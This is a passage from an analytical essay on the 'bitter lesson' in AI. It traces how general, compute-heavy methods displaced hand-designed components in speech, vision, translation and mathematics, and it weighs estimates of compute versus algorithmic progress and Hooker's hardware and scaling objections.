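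Some participants remember it differently. Frederick Jelinek, who ran a rival group at IBM and had hired Baker, calls Dragon "clearly the best" system in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), and Harpy the best of those that relied on templates and hand-written rules. He was recalling events from over thirty years before, and he says the project lasted six years when it lasted five. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* groups Harpy with Dragon as a Markov system. Lowerre's description is better evidence on this point because he wrote it in 1976 about his own program.

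Harpy can be called a knowledge-based system because of its content, but its method fits that label less well. People supplied the grammar, the junction rules and part of the pronunciations, while the sound templates came from training data. It ran one simple search over a precompiled network, an approach closer to what Sutton recommends. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* dismisses Harpy as brute force that "falls apart" when the vocabulary grows, and claims that it brought the field no closer to real speech recognition. Reddy concluded almost the opposite, that Harpy was one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

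Harpy used the least compute of the four finalists, so the 1976 result is poor evidence that compute beats knowledge. Stronger evidence came later, as memory and processing became cheaper. Erman and colleagues worried that Harpy's network would become too large for harder tasks, but noted that these costs were already falling.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats a spoken word as a chain of states, which roughly correspond to successive parts of its sounds. Every hundredth of a second, the process is in one state. It produces a sound measurement with a probability that depends on that state, then stays or moves on with a fixed probability. The recogniser has only the measurements and must infer the states. It can find the most probable path with one repeated step:

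score(j, t) = max over i of [score(i, t−1) × a(i, j)] × b(j, t)

Here a(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, t) is the probability that state j produces the sound measured at time t. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions and gives Harpy's scoring rule plus one extra term, log a(i, j). This may be why people who worked on both systems later remembered them as the same kind of system.

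Jelinek's group at IBM made the approach general. IBM had worked on speech before, but it started this group in 1972 partly because it feared that demand for computing power would eventually run out, and someone suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of it. The group treated recognition as decoding a noisy message. Given the sound A, it looked for the word sequence W with the highest value of P(A|W) × P(W). The acoustic model estimates P(A|W), the probability of that sound if someone says W. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that someone would say W.

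The group built its language model by counting words in text. It estimated the probability of each word from the two before it, and mixed this with estimates from one previous word and from none, because most three-word sequences never occur in the training text. Jelinek recalls that a linguist had offered to "just make a little grammar" for the purpose but never did. His group was still sure that grammar would eventually beat these crude counts, and hoped that parts of speech would help, but they didn't. Decision trees improved the language model, but not enough to justify the complication.

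Researchers, including Anna Rogers in her ICLR slides, quote Jelinek as saying "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." His own account is milder. He says the field adds linguists' knowledge wherever it fits. His group still used a pronunciation dictionary. But the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *signal symbol measure model* describes the group as moving speech recognition away from simulating reasoning and language towards purely statistical data processing, under the motto "There's no data like more data."

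By 1984 IBM's Tangora could recognise sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in close to real time, if the speaker had first trained it on their own voice and paused between words. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx removed the need to train on each speaker. Hidden Markov models then dominated until about 2010. The closest we have to a measure of their advantage over the older approach is Dragon's 51 percent against Hearsay-I's 69, but that compares whole systems that differed in many ways.

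People understood these models well enough to say what any number in Tangora estimated, such as how often one word follows two others. The training method repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the recordings more probable, and mathematicians have proved that it converges, though not always to the best solution. Everyone knew that the models didn't describe language accurately. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* explains that engineers didn't need them to, because they could add states to carry whatever earlier information mattered. A large recogniser still had far too many numbers for anyone to predict its mistakes, but a much more general method had replaced hand-written rules without much loss of understanding.

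### Deep networks and end-to-end speech recognition

Until about 2010, the acoustic model usually described the sounds of each state with a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves). Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of learned weights, then replaced these mixtures. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) compared the two methods on a benchmark of recorded phone calls. The best Gaussian system of its type had a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken) of 27.4 percent, and the network reduced it to 18.5 percent.

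The comparison by Seide and colleagues is particularly useful because they changed only the part of the system that scored sounds. They kept the hidden Markov model, including its division of speech into sounds that depend on their neighbours. They replaced a component whose numbers had a clear meaning with one whose numbers did not, and errors fell by a third.

For decades, researchers had improved Gaussian systems by converting the sound spectrum into a more compact form, partly modelled on human hearing, even though this threw away information. With deep networks, they returned to plainer spectra, and the networks learned more useful features themselves. The hand-designed features had helped the Gaussian systems but limited the stronger deep networks, much as Sutton's third observation predicts.

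By 2016 a system that combined several kinds of neural network was slightly better than professional transcribers, who got about 5.9 percent of words wrong in one set of phone calls and 11.3 percent in another. The 2011 test used different recordings, so the drop from its 18.5 percent error rate somewhat overstates the progress.

Designers then removed the rest of the structure by building end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sound into text with no pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov model. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) reports very low error rates for such systems on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings. The best get about 2 percent of words wrong on its clean recordings. OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, comes close to that rate without training on LibriSpeech.

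General systems still make more mistakes on unusual material. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compared 86 models from 26 organisations as of March 2026, cites earlier comparisons that found no single model best everywhere. *Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming* (2026) tested widely used general recognisers on recordings from endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera. The recognisers often got specialist medical terms wrong, and the researchers judged them too unreliable for clinical work. To address this, they trained an existing network further on speech from the specialty, in two stages, so human knowledge of endoscopy entered the system as examples.

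### Image features and ImageNet

Computer vision changed faster. Before 2012, most object recognition systems converted each image into hand-designed features, mostly of two types, then trained a fairly simple classifier on them.

SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each one. It blurs the image by different amounts and looks for points that stand out at some scale. It then finds the direction in which brightness changes most around each point and rotates the description to match, so that rotating the image changes the description little. It divides the area into a 4-by-4 grid and measures how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which SIFT rescales to reduce the effect of lighting.

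Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced HOG ("histogram of oriented gradients") in 2005 to detect pedestrians. It divides the image window into small cells, counts brightness changes in nine directions in each cell, and rescales the counts relative to neighbouring cells. A classifier then learns a weight for each of the resulting 3,780 numbers.

People understood these features completely. They could explain the purpose of each step and predict how the output would change if someone rotated or darkened the image. The classifier on top was learned, so people only partly understood the whole system.

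The annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. It measured top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among the program's five guesses. The best entry using hand-designed features had an error of 25.8 percent in 2011, when it won, and 26.2 percent in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012 with 15.3 percent, using convolutional networks, each with 60 million learned weights and trained on two graphics processors for about six days. They had pre-trained some of the networks on extra images. Without the pre-trained networks, their error was 16.4 percent. Within two years nearly all leading entrants used convolutional networks, and by 2015 the best had an error below 4 percent.

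Yann LeCun and others had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s, but they lacked the data and processors to compete on ordinary photographs. The 2012 ImageNet competition looks like a crossover point because progress with hand-designed features had stalled, while learned features kept improving with more layers and more compute.

Some of the gap in 2012 came from training techniques that either side could have used, but most of it came from learning the features. The winners trained their network on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of each image, for example. Researchers at Oxford later gave the older feature-based systems the same kind of extra images, which helped them about as much as it had helped the networks, but the networks stayed well ahead.

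The first layer of AlexNet, the network built by Krizhevsky's team, learned mostly to detect edges at various angles and patches of colour. A person can see what these detectors do, and the edge detectors resemble the first steps of SIFT and HOG, so the designers of those features had started in the right place. But they couldn't write down the content of the later layers, which respond to textures, object parts and combinations that are hard to describe.

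### Machine translation

The first machine translation systems were rule-based. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating selected Russian sentences using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Later systems such as SYSTRAN had large bilingual dictionaries and many hand-written rules for analysing a sentence, rearranging it and producing it in the target language. When such a system made a mistake, its developers could usually find the rule or dictionary entry responsible, but correcting it could break the translation of other sentences. Every new language pair also needed years of expert work.

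Jelinek's group applied its speech method to translation in 1987. To translate a French sentence F, it looked for the English sentence E with the highest P(F|E) × P(E), treating the French as a garbled version of an English original. The group learned the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. A conference rejected its first results in 1988, and a reviewer remarked that "the crude force of computers is not science".

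Statistical translation overtook rule-based systems over about fifteen years. By the early 2000s the leading systems stored a table of short phrases and their translations, with probabilities, and searched for the best combination. Google's translation service switched most languages from SYSTRAN to its own statistical system around 2007. People could still look up which phrase pairs had produced a bad translation, but the table had many millions of entries, none written by hand.

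Neural translation replaced the phrase table with a network that reads the whole source sentence and produces the translation one word, or part of a word, at a time. In 2014, researchers at Google reported that a group of such networks scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Two years later, Google reported that human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors in its new neural system's translations of isolated, simple sentences than in those of its phrase-based production system. The gain would probably have been smaller on longer, harder text. Still, Google had refined the phrase-based system for years, and it replaced that system within months.

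Statistical translation took more than a decade to overtake rule-based systems, and neural translation took about two years to overtake phrase-based statistical systems. Both of the replaced systems contained human knowledge, but the phrase-based ones contained much less, and replacing them mostly meant giving up a structure that people could inspect.

### Parsers and specialist models

Until the mid-2010s, programs that answered questions or extracted facts from text typically worked in stages. One component split the text into words, another labelled the parts of speech, and a parser worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence before the program began the task itself. Many of these components learned from annotated text, but people had chosen what each should produce. The annotation was laborious, even when it did not need experts. Jelinek recalls that housewives in Lancaster,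 led by a high school dropout, parsed English sentences for IBM because his group cared more about quantity than quality.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that today's language models use none of these parsers or logical forms. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text and must pick up whatever grammar it needs along the way. Researchers who looked inside BERT, a Google model from 2018, could recover parts of speech from its early layers and sentence structure from later ones. The old pipeline had roughly the same order, so the discarded intermediate steps were not mistaken, but people no longer had to specify them.

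*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) accepts Sutton's history but disputes the cause for formal grammars, which translate sentences into logic so that a program can draw valid conclusions from them. It argues that the logical representation worked, but the systems failed to scale because a linguist had to write each rule and curate each dictionary entry. If so, these systems lost because they were hand-designed rather than because they were understandable, and an understandable system could do better if something other than a person wrote the rules. The paper proposes a grammar-based system of its own, so this conclusion favours its approach.

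An older case shows that the general method can also be the better understood one. In the 1960s, experiments at Cranfield in England compared expert librarians' indexing of documents with automatic indexing by the words in each document. The automatic method did better. Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues wrote that this seemed "to offend against every canon on which we were trained as librarians". Pothos and Widdows connect the result to a later formula that weights each word by how often it occurs in a document and how few other documents contain it. In its usual form, the weight is f × log(N/n), where f is the word's count in the document, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. A person can work out by hand why a search engine using this formula ranked one document above another.

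Recent comparisons are mostly between specialist and general language models. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, a general model, correctly answered 90.2 percent of a set of medical exam questions with careful prompting, compared with 86.5 percent for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medicine. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds of WMT, the main annual translation contest, human judges placed general models from Anthropic and Google at or near the top for most language pairs. Some of the strongest dedicated entries were general models with further training on translation, so the two categories increasingly overlap.

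These results support Sutton on task knowledge, but they provide little evidence about understanding, because a specialist language model is no easier to understand than a general one. A programming contest provides more. OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with a version of its o1 model that had extra training on programming and a hand-written procedure for choosing which candidate programs to submit. It scored 213 of 600 points. OpenAI estimated that submitting candidates at random would have scored 156, so the procedure added an estimated 57 points. OpenAI later reported that o3, a newer general model with no procedure made for this contest, scored about 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal.

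This result fits the bitter lesson very well, because the hand-designed selection procedure gave a real gain and within months a stronger general model, o3, made it unnecessary. But OpenAI measured its own models, and the two differ in far more than the selection procedure. The comparison shows that o3 didn't need the procedure to score well, but it doesn't show that the procedure would have held o3 back.

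### Competition mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, worth seven points each, for top school students. In January 2024 DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which handled only geometry. It combined a symbolic engine with a language model trained on 100 million computer-generated proofs. The engine applied hand-written rules of deduction, such as which angles must be equal when two lines are parallel. If it got stuck before reaching the conclusion, the language model suggested an extra point or line to add to the diagram, and the engine tried again.

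The engine solved 14 of 30 past Olympiad problems on its own and 18 with hand-written rules for choosing extra points. With the language model, the system solved 25, compared with 10 for the previous best program. People did not understand how the language model came up with its suggestions, but bad suggestions could not cause a false proof because the engine, which people did understand, checked every step.

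That July, DeepMind entered an improved AlphaGeometry together with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, while students get nine hours in all.

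In July 2025 general language models did better. An advanced version of Google's Gemini, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, scored 35 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. The Olympiad's own markers graded its answers. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, whose answers three former medallists had marked. Neither model used a symbolic engine or a formal language. Google did give Gemini a selection of good solutions to learn from and some general advice on Olympiad problems, so people had still supplied some mathematical knowledge.

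This looks like a rapid repeat of the pattern from speech and vision, but the formal approach didn't clearly lose. In the same month Harmonic, an American company, reported that its system had solved the same five problems as the two general models and written the proofs in Lean. A small, well-understood program can check a Lean proof of any length, whereas someone has to read a proof in ordinary language to find out whether it is right. The score doesn't reflect this benefit. General models removed the need to work inside the formal language to find a proof.

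### Which cases fit the argument

A case history supports the claim that relying on understood components greatly reduces performance only if people understood the losing system but not the winning one, and the general method caused the win.

| Change | People understood the loser | People understood the winner | General method caused the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II to Harpy, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Partly; better rules and tuning also helped |
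| Hand-written rules to hidden Markov models, 1980s | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| Gaussian mixtures to deep networks in speech, 2011 | Mostly | No | Yes |
| SIFT and HOG to convolutional networks, 2012 | Features yes, classifier partly | No | Mostly |
| Rule-based to statistical translation, 2000s | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Phrase tables to neural translation, 2014–2016 | Partly | No | Yes |
| Symbolic engine or Lean to general models in mathematics, 2024–2025 | Engine and checker only | No | Unclear; formal systems kept pace |

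The cases that best fit the bitter lesson are deep networks in speech and image recognition, followed closely by neural translation. In speech, replacing one component and leaving the rest of the system unchanged removed a third of the errors. In vision, the contest winner made about 40 percent fewer errors than the best entry with hand-designed features. Both improvements were large, and both came from replacing hand-designed components that turned raw sound or pixels into something useful. The symbolic engine, the Lean checker and the search in hidden Markov recognisers instead combined or verified the output of other components, and people could fully understand these methods without an obvious loss.

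## How much of the measured progress came from computing power

The case histories show which methods won, but few of them measure how much compute contributed. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure this in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they collected data on systems' performance and compute use, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

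The quality of the records varies widely. The chess records cover programs from 1957 to 2019, rated from games against people until 2006 and from the computer world championship after that. The weather records pair the temperature forecasts of the US weather agency, NOAA, with the capacity of its computers. For protein folding, about 200 papers from the field's main contest yielded usable compute figures for only five systems. The oil records cover only the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, because the data from three other companies were too sparse or looked unreliable.

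| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes between observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 37% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30°F less error | 73% | 3% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
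| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

"Variation explained" (R²) is the share of the differences in performance that the fitted line accounts for. The paper's headline result, that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement, comes from this column.

### The chess estimate worked through

For chess, the fitted line is:

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions searched per second)

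In the formula, each doubling of search speed adds 73 rating points, whatever the starting speed. It gives a rating of about 1,800 for a program that searches a thousand positions a second and about 2,530 for one that searches a million. At Deep Blue's average of 126 million, it gives about 3,040. That estimate is roughly right, since Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 and the formula's typical error is 180 points.

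Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing compute. In weather forecasting, reducing the error by one degree Fahrenheit takes about a thousand times the compute. NOAA's computing capacity grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Thompson and colleagues warn that if compute stops getting cheaper, progress at the same pace will become exponentially more expensive. Brooks cited the slowing of Moore's law in his reply to Sutton.

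The formula fails badly for AlphaZero, which searched a thousand times fewer positions per second than Stockfish 8. By the formula, it should have been 726 points weaker, but it won their match easily. Positions per second is a poor measure of compute when one program does far more calculation per position than another.

### What the percentages leave out

Compute and programming ideas improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to compute alone also picks up the effect of the ideas. A high R² therefore does not mean that compute caused that share of the progress. Thompson and colleagues checked for this by relating the change in performance between observations to the change in compute. In chess, the variation explained fell from 88 to 3 percent, and the gain from ten times the compute fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55. The test is harsh because programmers need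 time to make use of a new machine, but it shows how much of the 88 percent comes from two trends rising together.

Their main defence is that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that compute helps. NOAA, for example, gives a forecast more computing time than it could in practice to see whether a faster computer would improve it. That is good evidence that compute improves performance, but it does not measure compute's share of the progress. They also acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra compute.

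The weather result matters most for the cost of understanding because weather forecasting has the closest fit to compute of the five fields, yet its forecasting programs solve physics equations that people wrote and understand. More compute lets these programs divide the atmosphere into smaller blocks, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times the compute. The European forecasting centre shrank its blocks from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Seismic models for oil exploration solve wave equations in a similar way. So most of a field's progress can come from compute while the field still relies on understood components, if those components can use more compute.

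### Old chess programs on new computers, and the reverse

Old chess programs still run, so people can test hardware and software separately. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for such tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version. hippke, a user of the online forum LessWrong, ran several.

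One set of tests slowed a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, to the speed of old machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports that it would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured search speeds instead of general processor ratings and moved the date to 1997. PC programs did not actually reach that level until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. People designed and understood both the search and the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, so these gains did not depend on giving up understanding.

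The opposite test ran an old program on a modern machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) describes a 1,911-game match on equal hardware between Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 rating points behind. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 PC, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a 2020 one. The new hardware raised Rebel to about 2,689, closing 274 points of the 1,215-point gap, so hardware accounts for 23 percent of the gap and software for 77 percent. The new machine was about 200 times faster, which should have added over 550 points by Thompson and colleagues' estimate, but Rebel gained only about half that.

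Over a shorter period the split was more even. Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute narrowed its gap to Stockfish 13 by 189 rating points. That is half of the 379-point gap on an independent rating list, but 30 percent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other.

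The share of progress that came from computing power depends on the period, because extra compute helps less and less. Stockfish 8 lost about 14 points when its search was halved from 17.5 million positions per move, but 335 when it was halved from 8,500. The 14-point figure comes from only 100 games, so it is very uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear. hippke concludes that no fixed percentage is a good answer.

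The compute multiplier calculated from a performance gap also depends on how many points each doubling of compute adds. The estimate that Stockfish's hand-written mode needs 8 to 60 times as long to match the network assumed 50 to 100 points per doubling. At 14 points per doubling, the hand-written mode would need about two million times as long.

### Algorithmic progress in language models

Nobody has run a full set of swaps like this for language models, so researchers estimate the split statistically. They define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

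Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard texts. Earlier work had found that the prediction error (the loss) follows a rule of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of learned weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better algorithms works like multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and estimated those factors from the data. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central figure means 2.7 times less compute each year.

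At this rate, algorithmic progress over nine years would be equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for nearly 60 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. But the largest saving between any two models in the data is less than 10,000-fold. Some older designs work better than newer ones at small scale, so the yearly savings may not compound fully over a decade.

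Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in performance by adding each factor in every possible order and averaging its contribution. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, and algorithms for the rest. The algorithms' share was about 41 percent between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7 percent between a 2018 transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and GPT-3. The researchers think the share fell because spending on compute grew so quickly, since they found no slowdown in algorithmic progress.

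A newer estimate from the research institute Epoch AI is faster and even less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They modelled capability as

C = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes built in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

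The possible range is 1 to 50 times a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20, while the other two families give 4 and 5. Llama 3.1 has the smallest k, meaning that compute adds the least capability, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is different and are suspicious of its figure, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. Their measure uses test scores, which include improvements made after the main training run. The 2024 measure excluded those improvements, and this difference may explain some of the gap between 2.7 and 6.

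### Why the shares don't measure the value of human knowledge

Dividing progress between compute and algorithms is partly a matter of convention, because the two multiply each other. Suppose a system's performance is its compute times its efficiency, and each rises from 1 to 10. Performance rises from 1 to 100, a gain of 99. Either change alone would have added 9, so the other 81 needed both. If we add compute first, we credit it with 9 and efficiency with 90, and if we add efficiency first, the credit is reversed. Averaging the two orders gives each 49.5, which treats them equally but doesn't show how much either would have added alone.

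Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer's benefit was equivalent to that of using about 7 times more compute, with a range of 3 to 46. They note that this estimate may be too low if the transformer also made it practical to use far more compute, because that gain would count as scaling in their analysis. Researchers also tended to introduce new algorithms and larger training runs together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the data.

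Even a perfect split between computing power and algorithms would not measure what knowledge of the task is worth, because most algorithmic progress in language models consists of general methods. These include the transformer, better ways of keeping training stable, faster ways of running the same calculation on a chip, and better rules for balancing model size against training text. That last improvement reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of leading models. None of these methods contains a rule of grammar or a fact about the world, so if algorithms contributed 40 percent of the progress, that whole share should not be credited to human knowledge of language. The main exception is better training data, which can reflect people's judgement of good text, and the 2024 estimate can't separate data quality from better algorithms.

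The estimates are even less informative about understanding, because an improvement to the training method counts as algorithmic progress whether or not it makes the trained model easier to understand.

### Hooker's objection about hardware

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

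Her main example is the neural network, because most of the methods behind the 2012 ImageNet result were decades old by then. Neural networks consist mostly of huge matrix multiplications. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are slow at these because they handle instructions largely one after another and lose time fetching data from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), built for video games, can do many such calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

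Hardware had earlier favoured rule-based AI. Many specialised AI machines of the 1980s ran logic-based languages such as LISP and Prolog, which suited hand-written rules. Hooker thinks this helps explain why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long. If so, part of the early lead of knowledge-based systems also came from the available machines and languages.

Hooker's recent example is the capsule network, an image recogniser designed to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better than convolutional networks. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which makes it expensive to test at scale. This doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to establish. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips tuned for transformers, which could hold back other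 designs such as text diffusion models.

If Hooker is right, a crossover point depends on the kind of compute as well as the amount. An understood component might seem to limit performance only because no common chip runs it well. Designers can sometimes build hardware to fit, as they did with Deep Blue's custom chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers try to influence chip design and write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available. But a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, by Hooker's figures, so few people can develop one for an unproven idea.

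None of this contradicts Sutton's history, because he claims only that methods able to use the growing supply of compute win. But it weakens the inference that a method is inherently better because it won. Anyone estimating how much performance is permanently lost by using components we understand would need that inference.

### Hooker's objection about scale

Hooker also doubts that returns to scale will last. In 2020 she pointed to two versions of Google's Inception image network. The later one had almost twice as many weights (41.1 million against 21.8 million) but was only slightly more accurate on ImageNet (80 percent against 78.8). This is weak evidence of a change, since a logarithmic relationship would produce diminishing returns from the start.

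Hooker returned to the question of whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and made a stronger case in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. There she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026) summarises the evidence in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many weights. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pre-training, the main training run, not how well a model will do on real tasks.

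However, training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of weights. It is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens (pieces of words). Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B had about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used about five times the compute of Llama despite having about 22 times as many weights. Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, in which case their own training compute leaves out the compute used to train the large models. These comparisons show that algorithms and data improved quickly, as the estimates of algorithmic progress also suggest. Showing that scale no longer improves performance would require comparing models of different sizes built with the same methods.

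Progress at the frontier has not slowed either. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the capability of leading models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before it, though their method often gives false alarms. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. So Hooker may be right that larger pre-training runs now bring smaller gains, but reasoning models also use a lot of compute, much of it while working out their answers.

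## Experiments that vary built-in structure as compute grows

Researchers have to train a design at several sizes to learn whether it gains or loses from scale, and they have done this for several kinds of built-in structure. Typically they train one system with the structure and one without it on the same task, add compute or data, and check whether the system that was behind overtakes the other.

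### Why the curves might cross

Training picks one function from all the functions that a network can represent. Built-in structure shrinks that set before training starts, so training has fewer candidates to rule out and needs fewer examples. But if the true function is not in the smaller set, training can at best find the closest function in it, and more data or compute cannot reduce the error that remains.

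Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, compares photographs with QR codes. Convolutional networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which is usually true in a photograph. In a QR code, one pixel is a poor predictor of the next, so the assumption doesn't help and can hurt performance.

Suppose that with compute C, a structured system has error 0.08 + 0.32/C^0.5 and a general one has error 0.64/C^0.25. The structured system learns faster, but its error can't fall below 0.08 because its assumption is partly false.

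| Compute | Error, structured system | Error, general system | Error, structured system if its assumption were exactly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3,100 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| 65,536 | 0.081 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The structured system reaches an error of 0.16 with 16 units of compute, while the general one needs 256. The curves cross near 3,100 units. At 4,096 units the general system reaches 0.08, which the structured system can't match with any amount of compute. If the assumption is exactly true, the floor is zero and the structured system stays ahead, with an error 4 times lower than the general system's at 16 units and 32 times lower at 65,536.

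A researcher who stopped at 256 units would have found the structured system ahead in every run. The only warning would have been that its lead shrank from a factor of 2 to 1.6. So an experiment that finds no crossing is weak evidence about larger scales, unless there is independent reason to think the assumption is exactly true.

How firmly designers build in the structure also matters. A hard constraint rules out some functions, as convolution does by forcing a layer to use the same filter everywhere. A soft preference only makes some functions easier to learn, through extra inputs, an extra training objective or the choice of starting weights. Enough data can override a soft preference, so it should not create a floor, though it may waste some compute.

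### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Brooks, replying to Sutton, counted convolution as human ingenuity. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested a network that drops most of this structure. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes the lists with an ordinary transformer, in which any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. The network has to learn from the images which patches are neighbours.

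They first varied the amount of data, training both kinds of network on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT, a private Google collection, and on the full set of about 300 million. They scored the networks on ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to their outputs, using a few labelled images per category. A small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more.

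They then varied the compute, using the full collection so that a shortage of data would not limit the results. Across 18 networks, the transformers needed roughly a quarter to a half as much compute as the convolutional networks to reach the same average accuracy on five tests. Hybrids, which put a transformer on top of a convolutional network, did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference disappeared for larger models. The theory predicts this pattern if convolution is a useful assumption that data can replace.

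The transformers also learned some of the missing structure. Each patch position has its own list of learned numbers, and after training, nearby positions had similar lists, with rows and columns visible in the pattern. Accuracy did not improve when Dosovitskiy and colleagues supplied two-dimensional positions by hand instead.

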